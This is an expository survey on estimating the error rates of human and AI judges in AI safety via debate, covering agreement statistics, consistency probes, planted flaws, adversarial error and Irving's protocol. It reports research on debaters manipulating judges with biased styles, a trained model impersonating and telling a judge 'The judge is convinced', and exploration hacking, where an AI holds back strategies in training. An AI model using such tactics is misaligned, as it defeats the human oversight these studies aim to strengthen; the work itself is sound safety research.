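Courts offer a natural use for these methods, because a trial judge hears the same case as the jury. The US National Center for State Courts asked judges in 290 criminal trials in 2000 and 2001 how they would have decided. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, reports that judge and jury agreed in 77% of these trials. If the two were equally accurate and erred independently, the accuracy of each would be

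p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.54) / 2 ≈ 87%

Spencer treats 87% as an upper limit on the juries' accuracy, so they were wrong in at least 13% of cases. The limit holds if judges are at least as accurate as juries on average and if their errors coincide at least as often as they would by chance, for example because of shared influences. The d/2 bound, which needs no assumption about shared errors, gives a minimum error rate of 11.5%. An older study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, covering more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s, found 80% agreement, which gives an upper limit of 89% on accuracy.

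Both conditions are plausible. Judges have more experience and sometimes see evidence that the jury doesn't, and a misleading witness can fool both. The juries' true accuracy could then be well below the limit. It would be 82% if judges were ten points more accurate than juries, and 76% if shared influences raised agreement by about 14 points above the level for independent errors. The agreement rate doesn't show which of these figures is right. Such an estimate can therefore refute a claim that juries err in only 5% of cases, but it can't support one.

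An "accurate" verdict can mean one that is correct by legal procedure or one that is right about the facts. Acquitting a guilty defendant because the prosecution's evidence was weak is accurate only in the first sense. Spencer's limit applies to either meaning if his conditions hold for that meaning. But it applies only to the trials studied, because the Center did not choose its four court systems to represent the country, and the analysis leaves out trials that ended in a hung jury.

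To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer fitted latent class models that also used the judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence.

| Model | Overall jury accuracy | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed model | 85% | 20% | 13% |
| Simpler version | 83% | 25% | 14% |
| Rejected alternative | 82% | 6% | 20% |

Spencer considered only the two models in the upper rows satisfactory. The third fits clearly worse than they do, but its misfit, judged on its own, could be due to chance. Someone who had tried only that model might have accepted it and reported a wrongful conviction rate a quarter as high as the one in the row above. The overall accuracy barely changes between models, but all three assume that judge and jury err independently given the true answer and the ratings of the evidence, so they would all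 miss an error that came from strong but misleading evidence.

### Kappa and the conference committees

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two judges would agree if each kept the same overall share of "yes" answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. In Kalven and Zeisel's trials, judge and jury agreed in 80% of cases and would have agreed in 62% by chance, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.47. In the later study, kappa was 0.38.

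Kappa doesn't translate directly into an error rate. Two judges who each err independently on 5% of questions agree 90.5% of the time. If half of the claims they read are false, their kappa is 0.81. If only 2% are false, their kappa is 0.25 at the same error rate, because two judges who approve nearly everything would often agree by chance.

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how far reviewers agree by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees with different reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

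| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, and kappa was about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In the 2021 repeat of the experiment, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) found disagreement on 23.0% of papers, 35% less than random decisions would have produced. The committees agreed least about which papers deserved the conference's most prominent slots. They picked 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common.

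The formula for two equally accurate judges would put each committee's error rate in 2014 at about 15%. That estimate is meaningful only if every paper had a correct decision. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and a personal opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. Some of it may be error, such as missing a flaw in a proof, and some may come from reviewers who care more about novelty than rigour. We can't tell the two apart from the scores.

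Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as the goal. If both committees chose papers by counting their references, they would agree perfectly but choose badly. As a rough check on correctness, the researchers counted citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. The reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are only a proxy for quality.

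### Fifteen experts and fewer than two judges

Agreement is most misleading when experts learned the same false rules. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) describes a study of 15 people who each had at least two years' experience running A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which version gets better results, such as more sales. Each expert looked at both versions from 50 past tests and predicted which had won. The original and new versions had each won half of the tests.

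The experts agreed fairly well, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.53. Yet only 48.5% of their predictions were right, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Their more confident predictions were right about as often, at 49.3%.

The experts' real error rate was 51.5%, but their agreement alone would have suggested a rate of about 14%. If they chose each version about equally often, a kappa of 0.53 corresponds to agreement on about 77% of tests, the same rate as between judges and juries. The formula for two equally accurate judges would then put their accuracy at about 86%. Condorcet's theorem does not apply to such a panel, because its members are neither independent nor better than chance.

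This measurement is small and exploratory. It uses only 50 tests, all from one agency's collection, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' accuracy runs from roughly 38% to 59%. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests, so it benefits if human experts look weak. A survey that Dooskin cites offers some outside support. More than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests and averaged 2.3 correct answers, about what guessing would produce. The paper's AI judges had the same weakness as the experts. Two Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the real results at only about 0.2.

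Dooskin sums up the experts' overlap as an effective number of judges. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' answers to the same question, n judges are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. More precisely, an average over the n correlated judges varies as much as an average over n_eff independent judges. With 15 experts and a correlation of 0.54, the effective number is about 1.8. Recruiting more experts of the same kind would hardly change this, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.85 here.

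However, judges' answers also correlate when the judges are right. If fifteen judges each err independently on 10% of evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, the answers of any two correlate at 0.64. Under the formula, the fifteen would count as 1.5 judges, although their majority would almost never be wrong. The correlation in Dooskin's test is a fair measure of shared error because the answers had no visible connection to the truth. In general, the experimenter has to correlate the judges' errors, which requires questions with known answers.

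The experimenter can estimate that correlation from seed questions. In the trap example, judges 1 and 2 each err on 19% of questions and both err on 10.9%, so their errors correlate at 0.47, and 25 such judges would count as about two independent judges. If the correlation were 0.05, they would count as about 11. The estimate depends on whether the seed questions contain the trap. If the experimenter doesn't know about the trap either, she will probably leave it out, and the panel will seem far more independent than it is on the open questions.

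## Probing for systematic errors

Judges who share a bias tend to make the same errors, so comparing their answers won't reveal them. An experimenter can catch some of these errors by changing a detail that should not affect the answer and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, she knows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if she doesn't know which. Such tests address biased and context-sensitive judgement, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe in *AI alignment is a human problem* as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

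### Identical résumés

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a white-sounding or African American-sounding name, and the name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows whether an employer should have responded to a particular résumé, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name.

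Suppose employers respond to 10% of résumés with one kind of name and 6% with the other. At least 4% of the résumés would get a different response if the name were changed. As with two judges who disagree, one of the two responses to each of these résumés must be wrong, so at least 2% of the decisions are wrong on average. The comparison doesn't show whether employers were too generous to one group or too harsh on the other.

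Irving and Askell suggest adding a debate to such an experiment. Arguing against a candidate because of their name would look racist, and some judges might then correct themselves. But these judges, unlike the employers, would know they were in an experiment. Judges who can guess what a test is for will probably look less biased than they are at work.

### Six changes to try

The same approach works for many other details. Each test needs care, because a change that looks irrelevant can give the judge a good reason to decide differently.

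| Test | What the experimenter changes | When the verdict may rightly move |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which debater speaks first | The debaters write new replies to suit the new order |
| Wording | The phrasing of the question | The new phrasing means something slightly different |
| Negation | "Is this true?" becomes "Is this false?" | The new claim is an opposite, not an exact negation |
| Length | Padding that adds no content | The padding contains a new reason |
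| Source | The name or institution attached to an argument | The judge can't check the argument and has to rely on reputation |
| Repetition | Nothing, but the judge answers again weeks later | He has learned something relevant since |

Repetition provides the baseline for the other five tests, because it shows how often a judge's answers change when the question does not. The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a judge reads 300 debates in both orders, several weeks apart, and picks a different winner the second time in 42 of them. Random slips would favour the first speaker about as often as the second. If he picked the first speaker both times in 32 of those debates and the second speaker both times in the other ten, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand experiments. The excess of 22 suggests that speaking first decided about 7% of the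 debates.

Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by having debaters write each round simultaneously, because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. They also made a version of each debate with the arguments swapped. Balancing the order stops it from favouring one side overall, but individual verdicts may still depend on it.

Experimenters can automatically generate test questions about probability. Irving and Askell cite work by Erev and colleagues, who used 11 numbers to describe gambles and reproduced 14 known biases by varying those numbers.

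### What inconsistency proves

Negation gives the clearest arithmetic. A claim and its exact negation can't both be true, so a judge who accepts both is wrong about exactly one of them. If he does this in a fraction q of pairs, then over all the answers in the test

e ≥ q/2

A judge who rejects both is also wrong about exactly one. Let i be the share of pairs with either kind of inconsistency, and w the share in which both answers are wrong. The error rate is

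e = i/2 + w

The experimenter can measure i but not w, because a judge who is wrong about both the claim and its negation is still consistent. If i is 12%, the error rate could be anything from 6% to 94%.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | Lower limit on the error rate | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random on 10% of answers | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| Accepts every claim | 100% | 50% | 50% |
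| Holds a false belief about 10% of the pairs | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The consistency test detects nearly all random slips and a general tendency to say yes, but none of the false beliefs. A physicist in 1880 would have passed it by accepting that light travels through an aether and rejecting the claim that it does not. A judge who has never heard of subgroup searches will approve a study that relied on one, no matter how the order, the wording or the author's name are changed. Consistent answers are therefore evidence of accuracy only if the experimenter has another reason to think that the judge's errors would make the answers inconsistent.

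The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the test, half of which are negated. Judges may find negated questions such as "Is it false that the data support the conclusion?" confusing and make all of their mistakes on them. If people never ask such questions in real use, the judges' error rate on real questions could be below q/2.

### Consistency checks on AI systems

Forecasts suit these tests because nobody knows the right answer when a forecast is made. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies them to AI systems, using groups of logically related questions such as a question and its negation. It measures inconsistency by arbitrage, the gain someone could guarantee by exploiting contradictory forecasts.

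Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. A logarithmic scoring rule scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Replacing the two numbers with 60% and 40% gives a better total score whether or not the event happens. But a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance is useless, even though it passes the negation check because its two probabilities add up to 100%.

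*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) applies a similar constraint to debaters. The researchers first tried an AI jury on 60 debates between different models, but only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous, and no human experts had checked them. They instead based their main conclusions on the fact that only one side can win, which let them measure overconfidence without deciding who won. When a model debates a copy of itself, its chance of winning is exactly 50%, so if both copies put their chances at 70%, they are overconfident by 20 points.

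AI judges also fail the order and length tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used LLMBar, a set of paired answers to instructions. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 32% of the time, so averaged over both orders it was wrong at least 16% of the time. Stronger models from MiniMax changed their verdicts 11.7% to 14.7% of the time. A measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for the small model and about 0.13 for the stronger ones.

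Adding an explanation to an answer is a harder test to interpret, because a good explanation ought to persuade a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) used answers already known to be right or wrong and included a control explanation that gave no support for the answer. Fourteen AI judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, and 10% when the control explanation was added. Most of the change therefore came from the content of the explanation, and only some from the new format. Tests of human judges need a similar control.

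### Manipulated debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on four detective stories whose culprits were known, so the experiment also shows how much error this kind of test can miss.

In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had tended to think that person guilty. Each debater gave three speeches, using only facts from the story, which the judges had not read. Liu and colleagues then produced new versions in which one side's later speeches used a manipulative style: anchoring (placing information early to influence later judgments), logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They applied each style to the true side and to the false side, in two variants. Each of the four stories therefore had 16 manipulated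 debates and one unmanipulated debate, for a total of 68.

The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
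| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect on its own. Each estimate depends on only a fraction of the participants, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the effects differ in size. The pooled result is therefore much better evidence that style can sway judges than that any particular manipulation, such as adding jargon, does.

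The 8.6 points are half of the difference between manipulating one side and manipulating the other. Switching the manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change at least 17.2% of verdicts, and an experimenter who didn't know who the culprits were could conclude that at least 8.6% of verdicts were wrong. Judges were actually right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second, so they were wrong nearly half of the time, and the test would have revealed less than a fifth of their errors.

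The difference between those two percentages may not show that speaking first helps, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a substantial order effect. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and they never reversed the order within a story. The stories in which the accuser spoke first may simply have been easier to solve.

Liu and colleagues also selected the manipulations for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged every manipulated debate in advance, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't estimate how much jargon or padding matters in ordinary debates. They may be a better guide to what happens when a debater looks for tactics that work, although a debater trained on human verdicts could search much harder.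 The extra-length version also added a supporting reason, so some of its effect may have come from judges responding sensibly to more evidence.

Noticing the manipulation might protect judges from it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Among the 242 who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but they haven't tested this.

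### Planted flaws

To measure how often a judge misses mistakes, an experimenter can plant known flaws in material that nobody has checked, such as by altering a number in a table or removing the control group from an experiment. She doesn't need to know whether the rest of the document is correct, because she only counts how many of her own flaws the judge finds. Changing only how an argument looks can't show whether the judge notices a mistake that is present in every version.

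Suppose a researcher plants 50 flaws in a set of AI-written reports and the judge catches 40, or 80% (with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%). The judge also reports 24 other flaws, which a specialist confirms. If the judge catches real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, the reports contained about 24/0.8 = 30 real flaws, and the judge missed about six. Software engineers use this method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

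The estimate depends heavily on how closely the planted flaws resemble the real ones. If the judge catches only 30% of real flaws, the same 24 finds mean there were 80 and he missed 56.

Planted flaws are probably easier to catch than real ones, for several reasons. An experimenter can plant only the kinds of mistakes she knows about. An altered number tends to clash with the text around it, whereas someone who makes a real mistake early in an analysis usually carries it through to the conclusion, so the rest of the text is consistent with it. In work from AI systems trained to win approval, the real flaws that remain are likely to be the ones judges overlook. If the experimenter plants many flaws, judges will look harder than they do when flaws are rare.

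A researcher who plants errors to test a judge can make the test more realistic by using real mistakes. If colleagues found and corrected an error in an earlier report, she can put it back and give the report to a judge who has not seen it. This still leaves out mistakes that nobody ever found. She can also ask specialists to guess which flaws are planted in a set that mixes planted and natural ones. If they do much better than chance, the judge may be picking up the same clues.

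A judge has to avoid false alarms as well as catch planted flaws. A judge who rejects every report catches every planted flaw, so the experimenter also has to check a sample of the judge's other objections and count how many are false alarms.

### When an opponent searches for weaknesses

All of these tests can be run with changes or flaws chosen in advance, in which case they measure average error. A safety argument about debate may need the adversarial error rate, the share of questions on which the judge is wrong when someone who wants him to be wrong chooses how to present the case. If p(x, v) is the chance of an error on question x with presentation v, the two rates are

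average error = Σ μ(x) · (average of p(x, v) over v)

adversarial error = Σ μ(x) · (largest p(x, v) over v)

Suppose a debater can argue for false claims in 20 styles, and each style fools the judge on a different 2% of questions. The judge's error rate is 2% if the debater picks a style at random, but 40% if the debater can tell which style will work on each question.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

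Suppose Alice honestly argues for a claim that depends on 30 true sub-claims. Judges always accept 29 of them but wrongly reject the last one 80% of the time. Their average error rate over the 30 sub-claims is 2.7%. But Bob chooses which sub-claim to contest, so he can pick the last one every time and win 80% of the debates. Repeating the debate won't help Alice, although she may be safe if the rules let her switch to another argument.

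A diverse jury helps if its members have different weaknesses. Suppose judges from each of three fields fall for their own field's trap 80% of the time and for each of the other two fields' traps 5% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of three judges from the same field falls for that field's trap 89.6% of the time. With one judge from each field, the majority falls for any given trap only about 8% of the time, so an opponent gains little by searching among the three. Diversity doesn't protect against a trap that all three fields share, and an opponent will look for one if it exists.

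Experiments with AI juries give mixed evidence about diversity. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-member juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

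In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), by contrast, three copies of one model that deliberated together scored 82.3 on a 100-point accuracy measure, 13 points above the best single judge and within the diverse juries' range of about 80 to 84. Three copies of a weaker model reached only 72.5, so the model's ability mattered more than diversity. But these scores are all averages over test sets, so they don't measure how well a jury would do against a debater that searched for a weakness the jurors share, which is the case that worries Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

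To measure adversarial error, the experimenter needs a real opponent, such as a team of people or an AI system that is rewarded whenever the judge is wrong. Irving and Askell warn that experimenters who pick debaters at random might conclude that honesty wins, and miss that practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. They suggest letting debaters train against one another and keeping those who win most often. Even then, there might be a better strategy that nobody has found.

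The experimenter should retest the opponent's best tactics on new judges and new questions, because some of those tactics will have done well by luck, as will some judges picked for their high scores.

Opponents that learn may find tactics missing from any list of known biases. When Kenton and colleagues trained an AI model to convince a deliberately weakened AI judge, with no critic to argue back, its solutions began to include impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic and then a reply to the critic helped the weak judge. With a critic alone, a stronger judge's verdicts started out better than the weak judge's but got worse at a similar rate during training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure in models trained against their own judgments, in which the models' verdicts did not reliably track correctness.

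Buhl and colleagues limit the need for worst-case guarantees by restricting their safety case to settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage. An average error rate may then be enough, provided it covers the questions the trained debaters put to the judge. Where one decision could be catastrophic, the adversarial error rate matters more.

Buhl and colleagues also warn that an AI system used as the opponent might avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies during training, so that the training does not reinforce them. They say nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out this behavior, which is called exploration hacking. If the model holds back its most effective arguments during the test, the measured adversarial error rate will be too low. Even if it doesn't, a failed search shows only that this opponent did not find a weakness with the time and training it had.

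## Turning the measurements into an error bound

A safety argument needs a single number that the judge's error rate is unlikely to exceed, but the tests produce several figures. The following example combines them.

An AI company uses debate to check whether experiments support their stated conclusions. An experimenter picks 400 debates at random and takes one question from each. A judge answers each question after reading the transcript for ten minutes, and a team of specialists answers it separately using the underlying data. The judge and the team disagree on 48 questions. The team also answers 100 seed questions, which aren't marked as seeds, and gets 4 wrong. The company's safety argument holds if the judge errs on at most 20% of questions.

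### From test results to a range

The disagreement rate d is 48/400, or 12%, and the team's error rate r is about 4%. Since the judge's error rate lies between d − r and d + r,

8% ≤ e ≤ 16%

Both figures are below 20%.

However, the 12% and the 4% are estimates from samples. With 95% confidence, the true disagreement rate is between 9.0% and 15.6%, and the team's true error rate on questions like the seed questions is between 1.1% and 9.9%. Adding the two upper limits gives 25.5%. Each limit is too low in at most 2.5% of such experiments, so their sum is too low in at most 5%. A less cautious method, which takes into account that bad luck in both samples at once is unlikely, gives about 23%, and the safety argument fails with either figure. The lower end of the range falls to zero, because the disagreement rate and the team's error rate could both be 9.5%, in which case the team might have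 made all the mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the team is as reliable on open questions as on seed questions, which may be false.

| Team's error rate on open questions | Range for e from the estimates | Upper limit with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on seed questions | 8% to 16% | 25.5% |
| Twice as high | 4% to 20% | about 35% |
| Three times as high | 0% to 24% | about 45% |

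Seed questions closer to the real work would reduce this doubt, but testing the team on more questions of the same kind would not remove it. For studies of AI research agents, Bowkis and colleagues propose drawing seed questions from completed research projects whose results appeared after the AI model's training data ends. The experimenter could ask the team to judge such a project from its early documents, then compare the team's answers with what the researchers eventually found.

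### Which extra measurement helps most

The experimenter can narrow the range by collecting more answers. The table shows how much it would narrow if the new results matched the old ones.

| Extra work | Upper limit on e |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Judge and team both answer 1,200 more questions | 23.6% |
| Team answers 300 more seed questions | 22.0% |
| Adjudicators settle the 48 disagreements and check 200 agreements | 15.4% |

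For the last row, suppose the adjudicators decide that the judge was wrong in 36 of the 48 disagreements and the team in 12. They also find two shared mistakes among the 200 agreements. The best estimate of the judge's error rate is then 9% + 0.88 × 1%, or about 9.9%. This option helps most because it measures shared errors, while the others require a worst-case assumption about them. It also uses the open questions themselves, so the team's seed score no longer matters.

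The upper limit on the judges' error rate depends on how reliable the adjudicators are. If the adjudicators could be wrong on 3% of questions, the limit rises to about 18%, which is still low enough for the safety argument, but if they could be wrong on 5%, the limit is too high.

An experimenter who can't afford adjudicators may still know something about the team's mistakes that narrows the range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest range the data allow when the reference is imperfect, without assuming independent errors. Its main example is a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory PCR test.

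Suppose PCR catches 90% of infections and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 infected people it finds 90, and the rapid test finds 84.6% of those, or about 76. The rapid test may also have found some of the ten that PCR missed, but no more than about four, because it gave so few positive results among people who tested negative by PCR. It therefore missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. The US Food and Drug Administration had initially required such tests to catch an estimated 80%, so a test that appeared to pass with 84.6% may have fallen short.

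The range is narrow because PCR's mistakes all go in one direction. The same could be true of the expert team. Suppose the team sometimes approves a flawed experiment but never rejects a sound one, and the judge approved 36 of the 48 disputed experiments and rejected 12. His 36 approvals must then be mistakes, because the team rejected those experiments. The team missed about 16 flaws in total. If the judge's 12 rejections caught 12 of these, he shared the team's other four mistakes and made 36 + 4 = 40 in all. If they caught none, the 12 rejections were wrong and he shared all 16 of the team's mistakes, so he made 36 + 12 + 16 = 64. His error rate is therefore between 10% and 16%, before sampling error. Four mistakes on seed questions are too few to establish that the team errs in only one direction, so the experimenter would need more evidence.

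Obradović also studies an assumption he calls the "tendency to wrongly agree", which says that when the reference makes a mistake, the test is more likely than not to make it too. If a judge shares at least half of the team's mistakes, then s ≥ r/2, and e = d − r + 2s gives

e ≥ d

so the range becomes 12% to 16%. The assumption sounds cautious, but it has to be true. In the audited example, the judge shared only about a quarter of the team's mistakes, and a range starting at 12% would have excluded the best estimate of 9.9%.

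### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Once the company has an upper limit on e, it can choose an error bound ε at or above that limit and build it into the rules of the debate. In Irving's proposal, Bob may replace the human answer on up to a fraction ε of the question distribution μ. An honest Bob can correct all of the judge's mistakes this way if ε is at least e, and some of them if it is smaller. But a dishonest Bob can change right answers to wrong ones, so an honest Alice has to find an argument that still works after the most damaging changes he can make.

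The damage depends on ε. Suppose μ consists of 1,000 equally common questions, and 99 of them ask whether a particular paper supports some claim. Alice needs a majority of the papers, and 66 do support her. With ε at 1%, Bob can overrule ten answers, leaving her with 56, and she wins. With ε at 2%, he can overrule 20, leaving her with 46, and she loses. With ε at 15.4%, the limit from the audited example, he could overrule all 99. That limit would be low enough for the company's safety argument but too high for Alice to win with this evidence. If μ covered 100,000 questions, even 1% would let Bob overrule every paper, which is a milder form of Wei Dai's objection.

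Bob has to decide which answers to overrule before the debate starts, or he could wait and reject whatever turned out to hurt him. But the complete list of his choices would be far too long to write down. Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, in place of the list:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The system saves a copy of Bob in his current state. This is Cliff, who can say of any question whether he rejects the human answer. The system resets him after each reply, so that his replies can't depend on what he was asked before.
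3. The system draws questions at random from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob decides the answer.

Alice and Bob both continue from the saved state, so each can predict what Cliff will reject.

The check in step 3 is easy to run because it needs only Cliff's replies, not human ones. With ε at 1%, the system might draw 2,000 questions and allow up to 30 rejections. If Cliff rejects exactly 1% of questions, the check would pass about 99% of the time, and if he rejects 2%, it would fail more than 90% of the time. The check shows that Bob stays within his allowance but gives no evidence that the judge does, so the company still needs the measurements.

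Irving leaves several problems open, including what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob can then reject only sets of questions that a program of limited size can describe. Real human mistakes may not form such a set, so Bob might not be able to correct them all even if ε is large enough. Irving suspects the protocol would still offer some protection, but he isn't confident.

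Cliff must also work out his whole strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate moves from claim to sub-claim, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. If two branches depend on the same data set, the system can't give each branch half of Bob's allowance, because a rejection in one also affects the other.

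The protocol also needs a known μ, whether natural or induced.

### How errors accumulate

A judge with a low error rate may still make a mistake somewhere in a long argument. If an argument uses n human judgments, each wrong with probability e independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per judgment | 3 judgments | 23 judgments | 50 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
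| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 20.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 69.3% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 91.1% | 99.5% |

If a judge errs on 1% of questions, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 judgments is about 39%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge's error rate would have to be about 0.1% or lower. The judge in the audited example, who errs on about 10% of questions, would almost certainly make at least one mistake.

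If the errors are not independent, the chance of at least one mistake can be as high as n × e, or 50% here, or as low as 1%, when the judge gets either all 50 questions right or all 50 wrong. Errors that occur together therefore do less harm than scattered ones when the argument needs every judgment to be right. They are more harmful when it needs only a majority, because they can make the majority wrong, while scattered errors have almost no effect.

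Company researchers face a similar problem when they combine several studies to judge whether an AI system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the odds start out even and each paper doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and the risk could be as high as 33%. The overall judgment could therefore be badly wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Comparing the papers two at a time won't always reveal the dependence, because three or more papers can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated.

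Repeating a check can also reduce errors, within limits. Buhl and colleagues propose holding several debates about each research paper that the AI agent produces and using the paper only if it wins them all. Suppose a bad paper has a 10% chance of winning each debate. If the results are independent, only 0.1% of bad papers win three times. But if 5% of bad papers contain a trap that fools the judges every time, at least 5% get through however many debates the company holds. Requiring three wins also rejects more good papers. A good paper that wins each debate 95% of the time wins all three only 86% of the time.

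### How many human judgments a debate needs

Fewer human judgments mean fewer chances for error, so it matters how little of a debate the judge has to read. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, about 23 bits are enough to check a computation with a million steps. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes 20 bits because it has to identify one step out of a million. She then reads three more bits, which are Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it depends on.

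Reading the location of a step takes no real judgment, so the human's chance of a mistake is closer to the table's column for 3 judgments than to the one for 23. At an error rate of 1% per bit, those columns give 3% and 21%. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's size.

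The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how many queries a debate needs when it also has to consult people about human values. Counting only the judgments that people actually make can also give false reassurance. If Alice is honest but the judge would wrongly reject 0.1% of her million steps, Bob can win by challenging any one of those 1,000 steps. Nearly all the judgments that people might be asked to make therefore need to be right, even though the debate uses very few of them.

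Li and colleagues calculate how many repetitions a debate needs when Bob can't find Alice's mistake himself and has to pick sub-claims at random. The number depends on how fragile her argument is, which they measure by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If her claim is false, one random pick from a well-chosen distribution finds a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. If a claim needs support from a majority of papers and Alice says that two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If a claim needs all n of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is n.

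If the debaters split the claim again at each of L levels, a single debate exposes the lie with probability at least 1/ρᴸ. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a lying Alice with 95% probability. Checking every sub-claim would take much more work, because 99 papers or sub-claims at each level make nearly a million at the bottom. An earlier protocol asks the human only one question, but the AI systems have to work through all those sub-claims. Li and colleagues also show that Bob and the judge can't do much better than ρᴸ queries if they can only query human judgment and not see how it works. To be right 95% of the time in this example, they need at least 58 queries in total.

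These results assume that the human answers are correct. If some are wrong, repeating the debate becomes a problem. Suppose an honest Alice takes part in 190 debates, the judge errs on 1% of the final questions, and a single loss counts as proof that she lied. She then has an 85% chance of losing at least once. The company could count losses instead, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% of debates and a lying one at least 2.5%. But reliably telling an honest Alice from a lying one this way takes about 800 debates, or about 2,900 if the judge's error rate is 5%. Counting losses also works only if the judge's errors are random.

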